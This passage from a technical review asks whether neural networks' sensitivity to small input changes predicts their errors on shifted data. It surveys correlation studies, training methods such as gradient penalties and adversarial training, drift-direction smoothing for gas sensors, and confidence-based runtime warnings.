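2. The mean squared error splits into bias, variance and label noise. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many retrained networks. Variance is how much those networks differ from one another.
3. If the training loss is near zero and the labels are correct, bias and label noise may be small enough to ignore.
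4. In a ReLU network with independent random weights, larger weights amplify input noise and also increase the differences between retrained networks. The variance is then roughly proportional to the noise sensitivity S.

With K classes, this gives

test loss ≈ √(½ × (K − 1)/K × S × a/s),

where a is the mean squared input value and s is the variance of the added noise. With ten classes and S × a/s equal to 0.5, the predicted loss is 0.47. Cutting S to a quarter halves the loss to 0.24.

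The third step is the weakest for predicting failure under shift. Retrained networks can all learn the same mistaken rule, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. They would then agree with one another on photographs of cows on a beach, and all be wrong. This error is bias, which the derivation leaves out. Forouzesh and colleagues found a poorer match for the least sensitive networks in their main comparison, even on familiar data, and they suggest that bias was no longer negligible in those networks. The measure may therefore be least informative about the best networks, which an engineer would want to choose between.

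The link was weaker in the comparison of VGG and ResNet networks from the first section. The correlation was 0.648 for the noise measure before softmax and 0.116 for the Jacobian norm after softmax. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, so the noise measure accounted for 94% of the variation in the first comparison and 42% in this one. The Jacobian norm after softmax accounted for about 1%.

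Forouzesh and colleagues attribute the low value after softmax to confidence. Because softmax is almost flat where a network is very confident, a network that is confidently wrong gets a low Jacobian norm and looks safe. This flatness may have helped among Novak and colleagues' networks. If most errors fall on images where a network is unsure, a large average norm partly reflects how many such images there are.

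Measuring before softmax avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the size of the logits. Doubling every logit quadruples the noise sensitivity without changing any predicted class, and Forouzesh and colleagues estimate that it also roughly doubles the test loss. Differences in logit size that don't affect the number of errors can therefore account for part of a correlation between sensitivity and loss. Forouzesh and colleagues suggest recalibrating the networks first, which rescales the logits so that the stated confidence matches the actual accuracy.

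All of these results are for new images from the same source as the training data. They support using sensitivity to spot overfitting when labels are scarce, but none of them measures performance on images from a new place or a new camera.

### Confounding by training settings

A training setting can change both sensitivity and error without either one affecting the other, and Forouzesh and colleagues' results on untrained networks suggest that this happens. For a fully connected ReLU network with M layers of H units and standard random weights, the noise sensitivity before training is proportional to (H/2)^M. This value depends only on the architecture, but it correlated strongly with the test loss after training. For example, (H/2)^M is about 3.9 billion for four layers of 500 units and 3.8 billion for five layers of 165 units, and after training the two networks had the same sensitivity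 and the same test loss. Forouzesh and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) developed a way to reduce this problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimiser. They stopped training every network at the same training loss, then computed 40 candidate predictors of the generalisation gap.

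They scored each predictor with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of network pairs the predictor orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A τ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. They also computed a controlled score by comparing only networks that differ in a single setting, then averaging over all seven settings.

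To show why the controlled score is necessary, Jiang and colleagues considered a predictor that ranks networks by depth alone and breaks ties at random. Its ordinary τ was 0.362, meaning it ordered 68% of pairs correctly. Its controlled score was 0.11, because it does no better than chance for the other six settings. A sensitivity measure that only tracks depth could likewise look moderately successful when judged by ordinary τ.

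Most of the predictors that Jiang and colleagues describe concern the weights or the training process. The best group was based on sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights, rather than the inputs, change slightly. The product of the layers' spectral norms is the standard upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. In their study, a bound based on this product had a strong negative correlation with generalisation, so it tended to rank networks backwards. A loose upper bound can therefore give a misleading ranking even though it is mathematically valid.

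Averaging over settings can still hide failures, so *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) scored 24 measures by their worst result. It compared more than 1.6 million pairs of training experiments with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. Every measure had at least one kind of change for which it always predicted the wrong direction. Most of the measures worked well when the training set size changed, but all of them worked poorly when width or depth changed.

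When an engineer compares two networks that differ in one specific way, such as depth, a measure's average record across many kinds of difference may not apply. Sensitivity would be more convincing evidence if it had predicted failure correctly among networks that differ in that way.

The effect of random labels on sensitivity was one of the clearest in Novak and colleagues' paired comparisons, but it depends on how sensitivity is measured. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels and measured the smallest noise at which a network gave its original answer no more than half the time. This threshold fell steadily as the share of random labels rose when they added noise to the network's internal activations, but they found no consistent relationship when they added it to the input. Their networks were convolutional and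 their noise was large enough to change predictions, whereas Novak and colleagues measured derivatives in fully connected networks.

### Invariance on shifted data

Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, 2022) tested 4,644 networks on shifted data, using more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. A domain is a source of data, such as one category of product reviews. Of the networks, 3,759 classified text and the rest classified images.

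Their measure, neighbourhood invariance, resembles the label flip rate. They run the network on each test input and ten altered versions of it, then record the share of the eleven predictions that fall in the most common class. If nine of the eleven predictions are the same, the invariance is 9/11, or 0.82. The network's score is the average over the test set, and a higher score means lower sensitivity. The calculation needs no labels or access to the network's weights, but it does need a sample of the shifted data, so it can't forecast failure in conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

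Ng and colleagues report R², the square of the linear correlation between invariance and accuracy. For networks trained and tested on different collections of small photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes, R² was 0.899 when they altered images with RandAugment, which randomly combines several kinds of image change, and 0.518 when they erased random patches instead. Two versions of a predictor based on confidence, which sets a threshold on familiar data and counts how many new inputs exceed it, had R² values of 0.655 and 0.640. Invariance therefore predicted accuracy better than confidence did when images were altered with RandAugment, but worse when patches were erased.

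The choice of alteration mattered even more for digits. RandAugment gave an R² of 0.764, but patch erasing gave 0.153 and a Kendall's τ of −0.135. Random flips and crops gave a τ of −0.316. A stable prediction is no longer a good sign when the alteration changes or removes the correct answer. For example, erasing part of an 8 can leave something that looks like a 3, and a mirrored 2 is not a digit.

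Ng and colleagues suggest a way to check, without labels, whether an alteration is suitable for ranking networks. They measured how much the alteration increased the entropy of a network's output, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Alterations that raised the entropy by more than about 0.1 on average gave poor rankings of the digit networks. This threshold comes from a single set of networks, so it may not apply to other tasks.

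They also tested published ImageNet networks, including vision transformers and CLIP (a model trained on images paired with text), on photographs that differed in source or style. With RandAugment, invariance had an R² of 0.709 and a τ of 0.724, which means it ranked 86% of pairs of networks correctly. The confidence predictors did slightly worse, with R² values of 0.607 and 0.622.

A measure that ranks networks well can still give poor estimates of their accuracy. Ng and colleagues predicted accuracy from invariance by fitting a straight line to networks whose accuracy they already knew. On the ordinary ImageNet shifts, the predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a standard classifier misclassifies them, R² was still 0.577 but the average error was 31 points. Someone could use such a score to choose the better of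 two networks, but not to show that the chosen network meets a required error rate.

Results on text depended heavily on the type of network. In one task, networks predicted star ratings for product reviews in an unfamiliar category. The best R² for invariance was 0.972 with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. With small convolutional networks trained from random weights, it was 0.662, below the confidence predictor's 0.761. Confidence also ranked the networks better than invariance did when Ng and colleagues compared both types together.

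The gap widened on clinical notes. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and none of the networks had been trained for it on medical text. For the convolutional networks, R² fell from at best 0.577 on ordinary text to between 0.083 and 0.213. For the RoBERTa networks, it stayed at about 0.7 with three ways of altering the text but was 0.030 with random word replacement. The confidence predictors also failed on the convolutional networks, ranking them slightly backwards.

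Ng and colleagues used a simple simulation to study the effect of distance from the training data. They trained 200 small networks to tell whether a point lies inside or outside a sphere in 16 dimensions, using training points near one pole, and tested them on points progressively further round the sphere. Close to the training data, the more invariant networks were more accurate. About 45 degrees away, the correlation between invariance and accuracy was near zero, and beyond that it became negative. In the extreme case, a network's output has become constant, as described in the previous section, and it has the maximum invariance of 1 however many errors it makes.

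### Results across 29 kinds of shifted data

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) independently tested neighbourhood invariance, alongside nine other predictors, on 1,444 networks and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each predictor by its rank correlation with accuracy. They report results for neighbourhood invariance on 27 of the datasets, all of them image datasets. Its correlation was above 0.7 on 15, between 0 and 0.7 on eight, and negative on four.

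The table gives examples. "Confidence" is one version of the threshold predictor that Ng and colleagues used. "Agreement" combines a network's accuracy on familiar data with the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer on familiar data and on shifted data.

| Dataset | What changes | Invariance | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Image background | 0.929 | 0.970 | 0.932 |
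| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.845 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs selected to be hard | 0.818 | 0.503 | 0.197 |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 0.790 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.540 | 0.669 | 0.508 |
| FMoW | Time and region of satellite images | 0.299 | 0.964 | 0.859 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | −0.513 | 0.296 | −0.637 |
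| CheXpert | Patient group in chest X-rays | −0.786 | 0.052 | −0.530 |

On ImageNet-C, invariance to small image changes became less informative as the corruption grew more severe. But it ranked networks better on new backgrounds than on corruptions, although a measure based on small changes might be expected to do the opposite. The size and visibility of a shift therefore do not reliably indicate how well invariance will rank networks.

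Shortcuts in the training data seem to matter more. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the networks learn to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people in the training data are women. Yu and colleagues tested them on blond men, whom such networks often confidently classify as not blond. Moving or brightening the photograph slightly doesn't make the man look like a woman, so a network that uses gender to judge hair colour will tend to give the same wrong answer. Invariance had a correlation of only 0.027 with accuracy on this group.

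Yu and colleagues tested whether small or unusual groups were the problem by scoring the predictors separately on each object class in PACS, a dataset of photographs and drawings without such a strong shortcut. The correlation for invariance stayed between 0.760 and 0.851, which supports their view that misleading associations cause the failures. The result also matches the gap in Forouzesh and colleagues' derivation, because networks that rely on the same shortcut have a common bias.

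Yu and colleagues tested 30 networks on CheXpert and 30 on CelebA. Each set had five training runs for each combination of two architectures and three kinds of pretraining. Runs of the same combination are likely to be similar, so each correlation mainly compares six kinds of network. The correlation of −0.786 on CheXpert is a clear warning, but it is an imprecise estimate of the correlation for other networks.

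Yu and colleagues also argue against judging predictors by R². In one example, a different predictor had an R² of 0.881 but a rank correlation of −0.911, because its scores fell almost in a straight line as accuracy rose. Squaring a correlation removes the minus sign, so a predictor can have a high R² even if it ranks the worst network first.

Neither Ng and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested the large multimodal models in wide use in 2026. In Yu and colleagues' tests on PACS, invariance was better at ranking networks that started from CLIP's weights than those that started from ordinary supervised training, but worse at ranking vision transformers than ResNet-50 networks. Ng and colleagues' measure worked in all three groups of ImageNet networks they compared, but less well for those with extra augmentation or robustness training (τ = 0.650) than for those with standard training (τ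 = 0.763) or with additional data or pretraining (τ = 0.707).

### Accuracy on familiar data as a baseline

An engineer choosing between networks usually knows how accurate each one is on held-out data from the training source. Ng and colleagues cite Miller and others (2021), who found that this accuracy correlates strongly with accuracy under distribution shift. A sensitivity measure is therefore useful for choosing between networks only if it improves on held-out accuracy as a predictor.

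Yu and colleagues tested ten predictors but did not test accuracy on familiar data alone. The closest was agreement, which starts from that accuracy and adjusts it. Agreement had a higher correlation than invariance on 21 of the 27 image datasets, and the confidence predictor had a higher correlation than invariance on 16. On most shifts, an engineer with labelled familiar data would therefore have ranked these networks better using agreement than by measuring their sensitivity to image changes.

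The baseline also has exceptions. Agreement correlated negatively on Camelyon17 and CheXpert, which suggests that networks with higher accuracy on familiar data often did worse on the new hospital or patient group. Invariance also correlated negatively on both datasets, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

Invariance is also closely related to familiar accuracy. Among the ImageNet networks that Ng and colleagues tested, the network with higher invariance on familiar images also had higher familiar accuracy in 92% of pairs. Invariance can therefore correlate strongly with accuracy under shift even if it adds no information beyond familiar accuracy. Suppose invariance has a correlation of 0.9 with familiar accuracy, and familiar accuracy has a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy under shift. If invariance is related to accuracy under shift only through familiar accuracy, their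 correlation will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A direct test would compare networks that have the same accuracy on familiar data but differ in sensitivity. The correlations that Ng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues report do not separate the effects of accuracy and sensitivity in this way. The best evidence that sensitivity can add information beyond accuracy comes from ImageNet-A, where invariance had a correlation of 0.818 and agreement only 0.197. But ImageNet-A is a special case, because people chose its photographs to fool a network that does well on ordinary ones.

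## Experiments that train networks to be less sensitive

Sensitivity and failure can be correlated because a third factor, such as accuracy on familiar data, affects both. Training experiments give stronger evidence of causation because researchers change sensitivity deliberately. They train one network normally and another with a method that makes it less sensitive, then test both on shifted data. If sensitivity causes failure under shift, the less sensitive network should fail less often.

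These experiments can't isolate sensitivity completely, because every method also changes something else. Training on noisy images makes a network less sensitive, but it also trains the network to classify noisy images. Penalising the Jacobian can reduce sensitivity just by shrinking the logits, which doesn't change any predicted class. Most methods also reduce accuracy on ordinary data to some extent. A negative result is easier to interpret. If a network becomes much less sensitive and still fails as often, low sensitivity isn't enough to prevent those failures.

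In experiments so far, less sensitive networks have usually performed better on images with noise and worse on images with fog or low contrast. The benefits have been small and inconsistent on unaltered photographs from new sources.

### Penalising the input gradient

The most direct method adds a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) credits this method to Drucker and LeCun, who proposed "double backpropagation" in 1992. Backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards through a network's layers. In the double version, one pass finds the gradient with respect to the input, and a second finds how to change the weights to shrink that gradient.

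Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the whole Jacobian of the logits. They minimise

total loss = ordinary loss + (λ/2) × average of (Frobenius norm of J)²,

where the average covers the current batch of training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sokolić and colleagues had already proposed a similar penalty, but computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues estimate it in a single pass:

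1. Pick a random direction v of length 1 in the space of the K outputs, and use it to combine the logits into one number, v · f(x).
2. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to the input, and square its length.
3. Multiply by K. The result equals the squared Frobenius norm on average, because a random direction picks up 1/K of the total.

For two separate outputs with weights 3 and 4, the squared length averages (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, and 2 × 12.5 gives the correct value of 25. With this shortcut, training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on handwritten digits and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

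On the digits, the penalty cut the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, but accuracy on ordinary test images rose only from 98.9% to 99.0%. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, left the norm at 4.6 and reached 99.2% accuracy. These gains were small, but there was little error left to remove. With only ten training images per digit, the penalty raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5%, and weight decay raised it to 84.3%.

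*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits worked slightly better than penalising the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities.

### Noise, layer norms and adversarial training

A second method adds random noise to the training images without changing their labels. For a linear score and a squared-error loss, this raises the expected loss by the noise variance times the squared gradient length, so training on slightly noisy images acts much like a gradient penalty.

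Another approach limits the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, for example by dividing the matrix by its norm after every update. If every norm in a simple ReLU network is 1, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This bound is loose, so the network can be much less sensitive near real images than the bound allows.

Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst small change to each image:

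average over examples of the largest loss at x + δ, for any δ no longer than ε.

In its simplest form, each update has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Move the input a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input, using the original label.

To first order, the worst input change of length ε raises the loss by ε times the length of the loss's input gradient, so for small enough ε, adversarial training is also a form of gradient penalty. If any benefit came only from a smaller gradient, the gradient penalty, noise and adversarial training should give similar results.

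### Effects on corrupted images

Kireev and colleagues compared these three methods using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to the test images, each at five strengths, and tuned every method for the best average accuracy.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Noise on every image | Noise on half the images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
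| Uncorrupted | 95.1% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 85.3% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 78.9% | 72.0% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 83.1% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Low contrast | 76.4% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.3% | 80.5% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

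Training against tiny changes can help with much larger ones. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 8.8 points using changes no longer than 0.1, which is about half a brightness level out of 255 per pixel value when spread evenly over the image. The Gaussian noise in the test was 22 to 53 times longer.

The gradient penalty gained only 3.7 points, and Kireev and colleagues conclude that it can't explain the gains from noise and adversarial training. The two noise columns also suggest that something other than the gradient matters. The network trained only on noisy images had its lowest loss near the noise strength used in training, and did worse on both cleaner and noisier images. Including clean images in training fixed this and raised average accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%.

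All of the methods lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast. A plausible reason is that both corruptions shrink the pixel differences that reveal an object's outline, which leaves less usable information for a network that has learned to ignore small differences. The size of the change doesn't explain the drop, because brightening alters the pixels about as much as fog does, but adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on brightened images, compared with 11 points in fog.

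Making the networks more robust to small changes also helped only up to a point. Average accuracy peaked at ε = 0.1, then fell to 79.4% at ε = 0.5 and 73.7% at ε = 1, slightly below ordinary training. In fog, accuracy fell with each increase in ε, from 88.5% without adversarial training to 54.1% at ε = 1. The best ε also depended on the corruption. It was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

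The choice of ε, the largest input change allowed during adversarial training, may explain why earlier studies disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, especially in fog and low contrast. Kireev and colleagues note that such studies used published networks without adjusting ε. When they limited the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change, a limit of 1/255 raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 corruptions to 82.7%, whereas the commonly used 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%.

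Training on noise also reduces accuracy more in denser fog. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), it reduced ImageNet accuracy from 67.3% to 65.1% in the lightest fog and from 51.0% to 39.6% in the densest.

Adversarial training can cause more mistakes than it prevents if corrupted images are rare. In the table, it raises the error rate on uncorrupted images from 4.9% to 6.4%, or about 30% more mistakes. It reduces total mistakes only if more than about 15% of the images in use are corrupted, assuming the same mixture of corruptions as in the test. If fog is the only corruption, it doesn't reduce total mistakes, however many images are corrupted.

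### Photographs from new sources

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the networks used a method intended to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or training on altered images.

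Two measures separate robustness from accuracy. Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that standard networks usually reach there when they match it on familiar data. Relative robustness is the change in accuracy on shifted data that the training method produces. Suppose adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy from 76% to 60% on familiar data and from 64% to 50% on shifted data. If standard networks with 60% accuracy on familiar data usually get 47% on shifted data, the effective robustness is +3 points and the relative robustness is −14. The network does better on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict, but worse than it did before adversarial training.

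Taori and colleagues found that standard networks' accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version, almost perfectly. Among the other networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond what that relationship predicts, had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightening or Gaussian blur, correlated better with robustness to newly collected datasets. But networks trained on brightened or blurred images gained little on those datasets, so the correlation didn't provide a way to reduce failures.

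Adversarial training did better on video, where the shift most resembles a small change to the input. Taori and colleagues took single frames and scored each network on the worst of the similar frames around each one. On two video datasets, adversarially trained networks had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but their average relative robustness among ResNet-50 networks was −8.5 and −0.7 points. They changed their answers less between frames than standard networks did, but were still less accurate on the worst frames.

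The benefit was clearer on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network, which also had layers designed to remove noise from its internal features, had effective robustness of 22.7 points and relative robustness of 5.7. Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and those gains were small and uneven.

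A smaller ε doesn't seem to solve the problem. Kireev and colleagues tested their adversarially trained network on 100 ImageNet classes, with ε tuned for corruptions. Accuracy on hard natural photographs went from 5.9% to 5.5%, and accuracy on renditions stayed at 33.2%. Even on corruptions, accuracy rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

More recent work suggests that the effect depends on which features the network relies on. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a review, cites a finding that adversarial training can reduce robustness on some out-of-distribution datasets. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer an explanation using a linear classifier with two features, one that always indicates the correct class and one that usually does so in the training data. In identifying water birds, for example,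 the bird's shape is the first kind of feature and the background is the second.

Suppose the average shape score is 1 for water birds and −1 for land birds, and the average background score is 2 and −2, with the same spread. An attack that moves every score 0.5 towards the wrong class shrinks the averages to ±0.5 for shape and ±1.5 for background. The background goes from twice as informative as the shape to three times as informative, so a classifier trained on the altered data relies on it more. If shape had been the more informative feature, the same attack would have increased reliance on shape.

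Wang and colleagues' results follow this pattern when the misleading feature matches the label very often in training. When it matched only moderately often, limiting the change to each feature separately improved accuracy on balanced test data over a broad range of conditions. They tested this only on artificial data. If this pattern holds for images, adversarial training could make a network less sensitive to pixel changes and more dependent on shortcuts. The invariance measures in the previous section also did worst on shortcuts.

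### A detector for haze and low light

Detectors used in bad weather often run after a restoration network that cleans up the image. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, measured the Jacobian norms of both networks on photographs with artificial haze. The restoration network's norm was between 1 and 3.5, and the detector's was nearly ten times larger. Some of this difference may come from units, since one network outputs pixel values and the other outputs class scores and box positions. But the difference fits their observation that slight changes in haze density caused large shifts in the detector's internal features, even after restoration.

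They then trained a single network to do both tasks. It uses the features from the detector's first three stages to reconstruct the clean image, and minimises

detection loss + 10 × restoration loss + 0.01 × norm of the parameter gradient.

The last term penalises sensitivity to the weights, not to the input. Zhao and colleagues argue that the restoration loss reduces input sensitivity, and they measured a lower Jacobian norm during training. Their mathematical argument assumes that, for at least one training image, reducing the restoration loss also reduces the Jacobian norm, which is close to what they set out to prove.

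They trained YOLOv8, a fast object detector, on artificial haze and tested it on 4,322 photographs of real haze. The full method raised mean average precision from 49.3 to 53.2, compared with 51.3 for the restoration loss alone and 50.1 for the parameter penalty alone. On 2,563 real low-light photographs, the full method raised mean average precision from 51.6 to 54.5.

This improvement is useful, but the evidence that lower sensitivity caused it is weak, because a network that learns to remove haze also learns what haze does to an image. Zhao and colleagues tried two methods that target sensitivity more directly, and neither did as well in real haze. Limiting the layers' spectral norms gave a score of 50.1, and adversarial training gave 40.8, well below the ordinary detector. The poor result for adversarial training is consistent with the harm it did in fog on CIFAR-10, although Zhao and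 colleagues report only one version of the method.

### Smoothing only in the directions of drift

Reducing sensitivity in every direction can remove responses the network needs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore proposes training against realistic changes learned from data, rather than against every change up to a fixed size. Landers takes a related approach for aging sensors, based on the theorem that drift matters only to the extent that it changes the model's output.

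Landers used three years of measurements from 16 gas sensors, divided into ten batches in time order. Each sensor supplies eight numbers, so every input has 128. The task is to identify which of five gases is present. Landers trained the networks on 1,610 measurements from batches 1 and 2 and chose their settings using batches 3 to 5. The final test used 8,523 measurements from batches 6 to 10, with no further training.

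Landers estimated the directions of drift before this test in three steps:

1. Use batches 1 to 5 to model how each input number depends on the gas and its concentration, and subtract that effect.
2. Average what remains in each batch, and take the four differences between consecutive batches.
3. Find the four perpendicular directions that these differences span. This is the rank-4 drift basis.

The training loss then includes one penalty on the Jacobian in these four directions and another on the remaining 124. Directional smoothing sets the second penalty to zero, uniform smoothing makes the two equal, and a hybrid uses a smaller second penalty. As a control, Landers repeated directional smoothing with ten random sets of four directions. The table gives averages over ten training runs, and the loss and accuracy weight all gases equally. The variance is of the loss across the five test batches.

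| Training method | Average loss | Variance | Loss on last batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.151 | 0.646 | 3.010 | 57.6% |
| Four random directions | 2.117 | 0.621 | 2.960 | 57.4% |
| Four drift directions | 1.244 | 0.340 | 1.950 | 68.0% |
| Uniform smoothing | 1.267 | 0.021 | 1.139 | 50.3% |
| Hybrid chosen for low loss | 0.987 | 0.179 | 1.493 | 66.0% |
| Hybrid chosen for stability | 0.968 | 0.043 | 1.085 | 60.0% |

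Smoothing in the drift directions raised accuracy by about 10 points, while smoothing in random directions had almost no effect. The drift directions beat all ten random sets on every measure in the table. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters when a network is smoothed in only a few.

This experiment doesn't show that direction matters more than overall sensitivity. Four random directions out of 128 contain only about 3% of the squared Jacobian norm on average, so flattening them leaves overall sensitivity almost unchanged. The drift directions may contain much more, so flattening them could also reduce overall sensitivity. A direct test would compare networks with the same total Jacobian norm but different flat directions.

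Directional and uniform smoothing had about the same average loss. Directional smoothing was almost 18 points more accurate, but uniform smoothing's loss was much steadier and far lower on the last batch. A network that always gave each gas a probability of 20% would have a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. Ordinary training had a higher loss than this despite its 57.6% accuracy, so it must have been very confident in many of its errors. Uniform smoothing reduced accuracy, so it probably lowered the loss largely by preventing such confidence.

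The hybrids had the lowest losses, which suggests that sensitivity outside the four estimated directions also mattered. The hybrid chosen for low loss had a lower average loss than directional smoothing in all ten runs. It used a penalty of 3 in the drift directions and 0.003 elsewhere.

The method also needs good advance knowledge of the drift. In a simulation, choosing a direction 20 degrees off the correct one multiplied the variance of the loss by 1.39, and choosing one 90 degrees off multiplied it by about 30. In the gas study, Landers used labels and known concentrations from batches 3 to 5 to estimate the drift. Landers could instead have used those labels as extra training data, but doesn't report how well ordinary training would do with them.

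Two other datasets give weaker support. For air-quality sensors, smoothing along drift directions estimated in advance reduced the average squared error only from 0.449 to 0.445, while uniform smoothing reduced it to 0.415. For electricity demand, smoothing along the estimated directions cut the error by more than a third, but so did smoothing along two random directions. The gas sensor results are therefore the study's only clear field evidence that the gain came from the choice of directions.

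### Smoothing a score for unusual inputs

*Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, 2024) penalises the input gradient of a score that detects unusual images, instead of the gradient of the class outputs. It trains a classifier to give low scores to familiar images and high scores to a large collection of other images. It then applies the penalty at images that the score already separates correctly, so that nearby images receive similar scores.

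With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the penalty reduced acceptance of unusual images from 11.3% to 7.9%. With CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, acceptance fell from 64.4% to 56.3%. The penalty improved OOD detection, but this doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on unusual images. Sharifi and colleagues also describe a competing method that widens the difference in Jacobian norm between familiar and unusual inputs, so high or low sensitivity could itself be a sign that an input is unusual.

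## Tests of sensitivity as a warning on single inputs

A runtime monitor checks whether a network's output on a single input is reliable, without access to the correct answer. The simplest warning sign is low softmax confidence, meaning a low probability for the predicted class. The network already computes this probability, so using it takes almost no extra computation. Measuring sensitivity takes more, which is worthwhile only if it catches errors that low confidence misses. It catches few such errors on ordinary images, because an input close to the boundary between two classes tends to have both low confidence and a label that is easy to change. The main exceptions are noisy and adversarial images, on which networks are often wrong with high softmax confidence.

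### Softmax saturation

Take a network with two classes, and let z be the gap between their logits. Softmax gives the top class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), whose derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

gradient length of p = p(1 − p) × gradient length of z.

Suppose the gradient of z has length 5. When z is 0, p is 0.5 and its gradient has length 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. When z is 6, p is 0.9975 and its gradient has length about 0.012. This flattening at high confidence is called softmax saturation. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a wrong prediction with z = 6 has the same small gradient as a right one. Saturation can also make inputs far from the training data look safe.

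If the gradient of the logit z had length 5 at every input, ranking inputs by the gradient of p would give the same order as ranking them by confidence, so any extra information has to come from differences in the logit gradient. For example, two inputs can both have z = 6 but gradients of length 5 and 20. To first order, the nearest change of class is 6/5 = 1.2 away from the first input and 6/20 = 0.3 away from the second. It takes experiments to show whether the network is also more likely to be wrong on the second input.

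Novak and colleagues examined single inputs as well as whole networks. For each of four image datasets, they took five fully connected networks that had fitted the training data almost perfectly, and plotted the Jacobian norm of the probabilities against the loss at 1,000 test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

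They explain this with an approximation. If the logits have gradients of similar length at every input, the gradient length of the correct class's probability q is roughly proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. This factor is 0.0099 at q = 0.99, where the network is confidently right, and about 0.0001 at q = 0.0001, where it is badly wrong.

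A threshold on the norm would therefore catch many low-confidence errors but miss the most confident ones, which a confidence threshold also misses. Novak and colleagues suggested that the norm could measure confidence, but didn't test whether it outperformed the softmax probability.

### Gradients as signs of unusual inputs

Several methods use gradients for OOD detection rather than failure prediction. One of the best known is ODIN, which Liang and others published in 2018. It has three steps:

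1. Divide all the logits by a large number, typically 1,000, before applying softmax.
2. Compute the input gradient of the logarithm of the top probability, and move every pixel value by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that raises it.
3. Run the network on the altered image and use its new top probability as the score. A low score marks the image as unusual.

The first step undoes saturation by dividing the logit gap by 1,000. A gap of 6 becomes 0.006, so p is 0.5015 and p(1 − p) is almost at its maximum. The second step raises the logarithm of the top probability by approximately the step size times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A larger input gradient therefore raises the score and makes the image look more familiar, which is the opposite of treating high sensitivity as a warning.

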